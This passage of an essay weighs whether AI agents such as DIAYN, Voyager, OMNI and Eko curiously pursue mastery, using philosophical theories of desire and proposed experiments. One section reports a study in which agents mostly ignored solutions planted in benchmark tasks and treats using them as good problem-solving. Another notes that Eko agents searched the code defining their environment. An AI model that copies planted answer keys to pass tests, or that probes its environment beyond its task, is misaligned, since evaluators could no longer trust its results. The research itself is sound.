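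OMNI comes closer because it responds to changes in how well the agent performs, but an agent can get better at a task without getting better at predicting anything. OMNI also selects whole tasks, while the policy that chooses each action optimizes only for the reward at the end. A definition of curiosity based on prediction will therefore exclude some systems that pursue competence, which was White's subject.

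The playroom agent of Barto and colleagues does better than either because it seeks events that it still predicts badly, although people chose those events. But its reward is also vulnerable to the noisy-television problem. If a bell rang half the time whatever the agent did, the agent would keep earning a reward of about 0.5 for each ring.

According to Amayuelas and colleagues, SENSEI also meets the first four requirements, because it explores where its predictions are uncertain and stores what it learns in its weights. It fails the fifth because GPT-4's preferences determine what counts as interesting before exploration begins.

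Eko is harder to judge. Agent 1 ran an experiment that nobody had asked for, with a block thrown while falling, and this appears to meet all five requirements. But other Eko agents accepted mistaken beliefs for hours without testing them.

Amayuelas and colleagues propose behavioural tests for systems whose workings are hidden. For example, an agent that acts in order to learn should prefer the more informative of two equally useful actions, and should lose that preference when an experimenter removes the signal that produces it. Eko has no separate signal to remove, so by the paper's own standard its curiosity has not been demonstrated, though it has not been ruled out.

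### Agents that ignored the answer

An April 2026 experiment suggests that language-model agents often ignore useful things they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three sets of tasks. In one set, AppWorld, they added a command to the help page, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task". In the other two, they put a file containing the solution in the agent's working folder. The table gives the range across three models.

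| Tasks | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |
| SWE-Bench (software bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 79–81% | 37–50% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant information. On SWE-Bench, an agent was no more likely to open the solution file when its name identified it as the solution to this specific task and included an instruction to read it first. More reasoning helped on Terminal-Bench, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. On AppWorld, the model used the solution in almost no attempts at any setting. Adding a file-editing tool made agents on SWE-Bench less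 likely to use the solution, perhaps because they went straight to editing.

Engländer and colleagues had a language model read what two of the models wrote after seeing a solution they did not use, and it found no case where a model suspected a trap. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution in 78% of these attempts, and in another 21% it mentioned the solution but made no plan to investigate. In one attempt it listed "solution" among the available apps and moved on to the phone app. These records look more like inattention than suspicion, though written reasoning may leave out some of what influences a model.

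An agent might also leave a solution unused because it thinks copying is wrong, which would be good conduct rather than a lack of curiosity. Agents rarely gave this reason. They stated a preference for their own approach in less than 1% of the AppWorld cases where they left the solution unused, and in at most 5% on the other tasks. Training could still have taught them to pass over answer keys without comment. But when researchers added a message right after the discovery, asking gpt-oss-120b whether anything it had seen might be relevant, its use of the solution on Terminal-Bench rose from 37% to 53%. The message did not include permission to copy, so inattention seems to have been at least part of the problem.

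Some agents needed the answer less than others. The open model GLM-4.7 completed 63% of AppWorld tasks without the planted command and 62% with it. But it still failed more than a third of the tasks, and gpt-oss-120b failed more than half, so the answer could have helped both.

The test also measures something narrower than curiosity. An agent that cared only about finishing its task would have good reason to use the solution, so ignoring it is a failure of ordinary problem-solving as well. The experiment did not test whether the agents made predictions or chose actions for what they might learn. It covered gpt-oss, GLM and Command A models, which are weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

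An assigned task may have narrowed the agents' attention. In White's terms, an agent halfway through a task is more like an animal looking for food than one with time to spare. The agents in the early Eko runs had no task, and some searched the code that defined their island. Researchers could separate curiosity from the search for an answer by running the same model with and without a task, and planting something odd but useless for it to find.

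## Whether any of these systems wants to master things

Amayuelas and colleagues' requirements for curiosity concern prediction, so an agent can want to be good at something without meeting them. A violinist, for example, may practise for years to play well and have little interest in predicting how violins behave. Whether a machine can want mastery depends on what wanting is, which philosophers dispute. The dispositional account defines a desire as a tendency to act, and the reward theory defines it by its role in a certain kind of learning. Interpretationists hold that an agent has whatever desires make the best sense of its behaviour. These accounts usually lead to the same conclusion about whether a person wants something, but often to different conclusions about a machine.

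### Three accounts of desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the dispositional account as the most widely held. In its simplest form, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that bring it about. That version is too broad, because a woman who tends to stutter would then count as wanting to stutter. A better version adds beliefs, so that someone wants a mango if she is disposed to do whatever she believes will get her one. She may have this disposition without acting on it, because she is asleep or wants something else more.

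Even the better version of the dispositional account of desire has trouble explaining Radioman, a character in a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across, but he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He is disposed to turn radios on, yet he does not seem to want them on.

Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly's reward theory avoids this result. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, sets out their view before revising it. To want something for its own sake, on their theory, is to treat it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning. The brain's reward system constantly compares two values:

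learning signal = reward received − reward expected

In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back as his partner approaches, and his partner smiles. Suppose his brain expected a reward of 0.2 and the smile is worth 1. The signal is the difference, +0.8, and Juan becomes more likely to repeat the step. His brain treats the smile as a reward, so he wants it, probably because it signifies something else he wants, such as approval. Turning on a radio produces no such signal in Radioman, so he does not want the radios on.

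People also have desires that they are not thinking about. Schroeder's condition for these desires is that the brain is organised so that representing the desired thing would help to produce a learning signal. Pober compares this organisation to a light bulb with a switch, whose wiring is there even when nobody touches the switch. The brain's organisation likewise remains during sleep, so a sleeping person can keep her desires.

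On this theory, neither action nor pleasure is essential to desire, as the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* notes. It is hard to accept the consequence that a creature could want sunny days without feeling any better when the sun came out or being inclined to do anything about the weather.

Pober's revision ties desire to the reward a system expects instead of the reward it receives. His example is Marge, who is sure she will hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. The original theory seems to imply that she wanted them all along. In Pober's version, she starts to want them when her reward system learns to expect reward from them.

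Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that an agent has beliefs and desires if they make sense of its behaviour as rational, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini summarise the view in *AI Wellbeing*. They do not identify a desire with any particular part of the brain. Acting to get something, paying attention to it and enjoying it are all evidence of wanting it, but none of these signs is necessary.

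### What DIAYN's reward is about

A reward drives DIAYN's learning during training, so the reward theory can apply. But the reward measures how easily a second network can recognise a skill, so a half cheetah that falls over in a distinctive way gets as much reward as one that runs. The theory could therefore attribute to the agent at most a desire to be recognisable, rather than a desire to be good at anything.

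That desire would also end with training. Pausing a run overnight wouldn't end it, because everything that produces the learning signal is still in place, much as it is in a sleeping person. But if engineers delete the second network and keep the policy, nothing the robot does can produce the signal any more. On the reward theory, the robot then wants nothing, even though it still runs and flips.

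The dispositional account can give the opposite answer about the finished robot. A policy that runs backwards whenever it receives skill number 7 is disposed to run backwards, so on the simplest version of the account it wants to. The version with beliefs is harder to satisfy, because the policy turns each state directly into an action and has no separate record of what it expects the action to achieve. Neither version implies that the robot wants mastery, since it would run backwards just as readily after doing so perfectly a million times.

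The two accounts differ here because an agent does not necessarily pursue the reward that shaped it. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a similar claim that an AI can reach a training target by behaving as though it wants things, without wanting that target in particular.

A reward could in principle be for mastery. The playroom agent of Barto and colleagues comes closer to this than DIAYN does, because its reward depended on how reliably it could produce an event. But that reward disappeared with success, so on the reward theory the agent wanted surprising bells and music, and stopped wanting them once it could reliably produce them. A reward for becoming more able, such as one based on the rise in success rate on a task, would be a better match. OMNI calculates something close to this rise, but uses it only to choose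 tasks, not as the policy's reward.

DIAYN has a good claim to be an agent, even if it lacks the desire to master things. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning, which learn from correct answers, are not. Both kinds of system learn to give different outputs for different inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how far an output helps to bring about something else. DIAYN's agent showed this sensitivity when it learned to leave a hallway where it got little reward to reach a room where it got more.

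Butlin's *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) distinguishes desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food, because experiments show that the two influence action in different ways. It criticises Schroeder's theory for not drawing this distinction sharply. DIAYN's reward is more like a drive than a desire in this sense. It pushes behaviour towards being recognisable, but the policy has no representation of recognisability that it could use to plan.

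### Voyager's stated aim

Voyager's prompt explicitly includes mastery as a goal, to "become the best Minecraft player in the world". GPT-4 receives this prompt each time it chooses a task.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents of this general kind have desires on most leading theories. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town where language models control the characters. One character started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and built their answers into the plan. The goal was a sentence with a clear meaning, and it caused the character to behave as one would expect of a person who wanted to hold a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a system like this will also satisfy the dispositional and interpretationist accounts of desire. They describe Voyager as an agent designed to perfect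 its capacities.

Interpretationism makes sense of some of Voyager's mistakes. When it tried to make a copper sword, it behaved like someone who wanted a new item and wrongly believed that the game had copper swords. But interpretationism does not require taking a stated aim at face value, and Voyager's behaviour fits a desire for new items better than a desire to be the best player. Voyager stores a program after one success and moves on, whereas a player who wanted to excel would practise. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Voyager's prompt forbids building and trading, which a good player would also need to learn.

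On the reward theory, Voyager wants nothing, because it has no reward signal. The critic's verdict is not a reward, even though Voyager keeps programs that pass and discards ones that fail. A reward system learns from the difference between expected and actual reward, but Voyager saves a passing program in the same way whether success was certain or very unlikely.

Butlin reaches a negative verdict on similar agents for different reasons. Sorbonne Université's course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise his paper *The agency in language agents*. Butlin accepts that the Smallville characters are agents, because their memories and reflections help them learn which actions serve their goals. He also thinks that their explicit goals bring them a step closer to having desires than ordinary reinforcement learners are, since those learners' goals are only implicit in the reward.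 But the Radioman case shows that a state can cause goal-directed action without being a desire, so Butlin adds two conditions.

One condition for wanting something is that the agent uses the goal in practical reasoning, choosing actions by a process whose function is to serve that goal. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text. Experiments are needed to tell whether it has also learned to reason toward goals or only to imitate people who do. The other condition is that the agent acquires and changes its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. People drop aims that keep frustrating them, find new ones through what they do, and sometimes reject a desire on reflection. The Smallville characters reflect on their memories but not on their goals, which their designers fixed.

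Voyager arguably meets the first condition, since it often chooses tasks based on what it needs next. It clearly fails the second, because its goal sentence stays the same however many items it collects, and a hundred failures would not lead it to give up Minecraft. The slides raise the question of whether such conditions are necessary for desire or only typical of human desire. The second condition does seem too strict for the simplest cases, because a baby presumably wants warmth long before it can revise what it wants. But it is a sensible test for a desire to excel at something, which people normally develop by trying an activity and finding that it suits them.

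### Where OMNI's agent begins and ends

In OMNI, the policy that performs the tasks is separate from the formula and the language model that help choose them. If only the policy counts as the agent, the agent at most wants to complete whatever task it receives. But the whole system, if that is the agent, is disposed to keep extending its range of useful skills, and an interpretationist might reasonably say that it wants to.

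Where we draw the system's boundary matters less under the reward theory of desire. The learning signal comes only from finishing tasks, so even the whole system has no reward-based desire for new skills.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the whole agent, not only the language model inside it. They compare the model to a person's cerebral cortex, which does most of the thinking but isn't the whole person. To avoid attributing minds to puppets, they add a "Reality Requirement". According to the Sorbonne slides, something has mental states only if no other being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour fully explain what it does. A marionette fails this requirement because its puppeteer's beliefs and desires explain its every movement.

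OMNI's policy passes the Reality Requirement, because GPT-3 affects which tasks it gets but does not influence its individual moves. Voyager's character passes only if GPT-4 counts as part of Voyager. If GPT-4 is a separate being with its own beliefs and desires, the character looks very much like a marionette. The Reality Requirement cannot settle whether GPT-4 is part of Voyager, because that has to be decided before the requirement can be applied.

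*Desire homuncularism* offers a stricter test. It holds that a real mind's caring is built up from the caring of its many simpler parts. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, has a complicated model of the game, but its goal is as simple as a thermostat's. The same may be true of language models, which the philosopher Keith Frankish describes as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a lot and want nothing. OMNI would fail the test because no part of it has any stake in becoming more capable. But applying the test requires some way to tell when a simple part cares about something, which is no easier for a nerve cell than for a line of code.

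It is also unclear when an agent built on a language model begins and ends. *Position* (2025) argues that such agents lack the stable identity, continuity and consistency that people expect of normal agents, which makes it doubtful whether they are agents at all. An abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists several candidates for the mind in a language model, including a single running instance and a persona the model takes on.

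All thirteen agents in Eko's main experiment used the same model, yet agent 12 kept to pictures while agent 9 tried one activity after another. If desires belonged to the model alone, all thirteen agents would have the same ones, and no desire could last longer than an hour if it belonged to a single session. Agent 12's interest in making a new picture is easiest to attribute to the model and its files together, because the files listed its past pictures and the preference for something different came from the model.

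Nachkov and colleagues' earlier agent lacked even this much continuity. When they asked it to choose more novel tasks, it did so on the next run, but it did not save their feedback, so the effect soon disappeared. It could answer questions about the agent described in a folder of code but failed when asked about itself, apparently because it did not recognize the code as its own.

### Whether a frozen model can want anything

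Eko had no assigned task, so a disposition to seek skill is more plausible in its case than in Voyager's. Cloos and colleagues report that one agent set itself the challenge of reaching a height of 30 units, a number with no significance on the island. On the dispositional account, some agents wanted to get better at particular things, such as throwing blocks higher.

Under the reward theory, Eko did not want to master anything, because Claude's weights did not change on the island and so no success there could trigger reward-based learning. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, but that training had finished before the first session. Unlike a sleeping person, who resumes learning from rewards on waking, Eko would not have resumed it when its next session began.

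The reward theory's verdict is hard to believe when applied to a person. Someone whose reward learning stopped after an injury might still go to the kitchen when she says she would like tea, and most people would say that she wants tea. A defender of the theory could reply that her old desires have left habits behind. But she might also make sensible plans in a kitchen she has never seen, which habit would not easily explain.

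The theory may also not have been meant to cover such machines. Pober explains that he, Arpaly and Schroeder start from what desires typically do, such as cause intentional action, and then look for the brain system that does this. They argue that in people and other mammals it is the reward system. The same method might identify something quite different in a language-model agent, perhaps a lasting pattern in the model's activity. The theory is therefore stronger evidence about what desires are in mammals than about whether Eko can have any.

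*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes a more permissive view, arguing that the ordinary practice of attributing beliefs and desires to language models is a reason to accept those attributions, though further evidence could defeat it. The paper recommends more caution about consciousness. If desire is a matter of behaviour and its causes, this approach could let us attribute desires to Eko without settling whether it is conscious. But on theories that make pleasure essential to desire, Eko wants to throw blocks higher only if it would enjoy doing so, which is unknown.

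### Instructions and borrowed goals

An obvious objection is that a goal in a prompt is an instruction and not a want. A clerk who files papers because her manager asked her to may have no interest in filing. Philosophers distinguish wanting something for its own sake from wanting it as a means, as the clerk may want to file papers in order to be paid. They also describe realizer desires, which are desires for something that counts as an instance of what one wants. Someone who wants to be tolerant may want to avoid shouting at a noisy neighbour, because that is one way of being tolerant.

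If GPT-4 wants anything when it runs Voyager, it may want to do what the prompt asks, and it would then look for new items because the prompt asks it to. This would explain why a different prompt could redirect it immediately. Nachkov and colleagues argue more generally that an agent that invents its own goals always does so within limits set by its design or its system prompt, even one as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact".

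The best reply is that people get most of their goals from others too. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Ben, who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win. He wants this for its own sake, but he was not born wanting it. Cédric Colas and colleagues built a research programme on a similar idea, which they called Vygotskian autotelic agents. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that children first use language with other people, then turn it inward to direct their own thinking. Colas and colleagues proposed in 2022 that artificial agents should likewise absorb language and culture and use them to imagine and pursue their own goals.

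The reply shows that a goal that comes from other people's words can be a real desire, but not that every such goal is one. When Ben adopts a hockey team, his interest lasts after the friend who took him to the game has gone home. It competes with his other interests, and years of bad seasons may weaken it. Voyager's goal has to appear in the prompt every time GPT-4 chooses a task, and no experience can strengthen or weaken it. The request for novelty that Nachkov and colleagues gave their agent lasted for less time than Voyager's goal.

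Eko fits the Vygotskian picture better. Its exploring did not depend on the curiosity file, so a likely source is the model's training on writing by people who build, play and compete. But Vygotsky's child learns by doing things with other people and already has wants of its own, while a language model starts by learning to predict text. The model may therefore have learned to describe accurately what curious people do without acquiring their motive. This again raises Butlin's question about practical reasoning, which a philosophical argument about where goals come from cannot answer.

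### White's marks of effectance

White described the effectance motive by what animals and children do, which gives a different standard. The table compares each system against three of his signs of the motive.

| System | Keeps going without outside reward | Chooses actions for their effects | Moves on after mastery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | Yes, during training | Only for effects that identify a skill | No |
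| Voyager | Yes, while the prompt asks it to | Yes, mostly to obtain new items | Yes, after one success |
| OMNI | No; the policy needs a reward for the assigned task | Only to complete that task | The curriculum does, but the policy does not |
| Eko | Yes, though messages restart it | Yes | Often, though some agents repeated one kind of activity |

Of these systems, Eko most fully shows the marks of wanting to master things. It shows moving on least clearly, though agent 12, which keeps changing its pictures, is more like a child who keeps drawing than a rat that loses interest in an object.

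These marks do not require an animal to want mastery as such. A rat that handles a new object may only want to touch it and see what happens, and become more competent as a result. Systems could also gain skill while pursuing something else. Voyager's stated aim mentions mastery, but its behaviour mostly serves collecting. Eko's agents usually aimed at a tower, a picture or a record, and became more skilful along the way. So Eko could be the closest match to White's motive even if no agent on the island ever wanted to be competent in general.

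### Interventions that could tell wanting from obeying

Even without the curiosity file, Eko's instructions contained other suggestions. A stricter test would also replace the invitation to do whatever it wanted with a bare "Continue" and provide blank memory files. If the agents still recorded and practised techniques, the habit would be hard to attribute to the prompt.

An experimenter could test whether Voyager prefers novelty by removing the request for it from the prompt and asking Voyager to repeat one program until it never failed. If Voyager did this for as long as the prompt asked, its earlier search for new items would look more like obedience than a preference. If it kept returning to new items across many such prompts, that would be evidence of a preference in GPT-4 itself.

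Offering an agent an easier route to the reward would show whether it wants mastery or only what mastery produces. Suppose Voyager had a command that produced any item it named. An agent that wanted only to collect items would use the command every time, and its library would stop growing, whereas one that wanted to become good at the game would still learn to make some of the items itself. For DIAYN, the formula already determines the answer. If the robot had a lamp with fifty colours that the second network could see, it could earn the maximum reward for fifty skills without learning to walk.

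OMNI's policy never chooses its own task, so an experimenter would have to give it a choice, for instance between a task it always completes and one it completes half the time, with the same reward for each. A policy trained to collect as much reward as possible should learn to pick the task it has mastered. The curriculum would pick the harder task if the success rate on it was still changing. These opposite choices would show that the part of OMNI that acts and the part that seeks new skills have different aims.

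For Eko, the most interesting test would copy Harry Harlow's experiments, in which rewards weakened monkeys' own interest in puzzles. An experimenter could offer Eko points for every tower, withdraw them after ten hours and see whether it built fewer towers than agents that were never offered points. Because Eko's weights are fixed, any drop would have to come from its files or the current session. Deleting every mention of points from the files would show which. A drop would not prove that Eko had wanted to build towers before, since a model could have learned from human writing that people lose interest when payment stops. A better sign would be an agent that, after hours of dull assigned work, used a few free minutes to return to a half-finished project nobody had mentioned.
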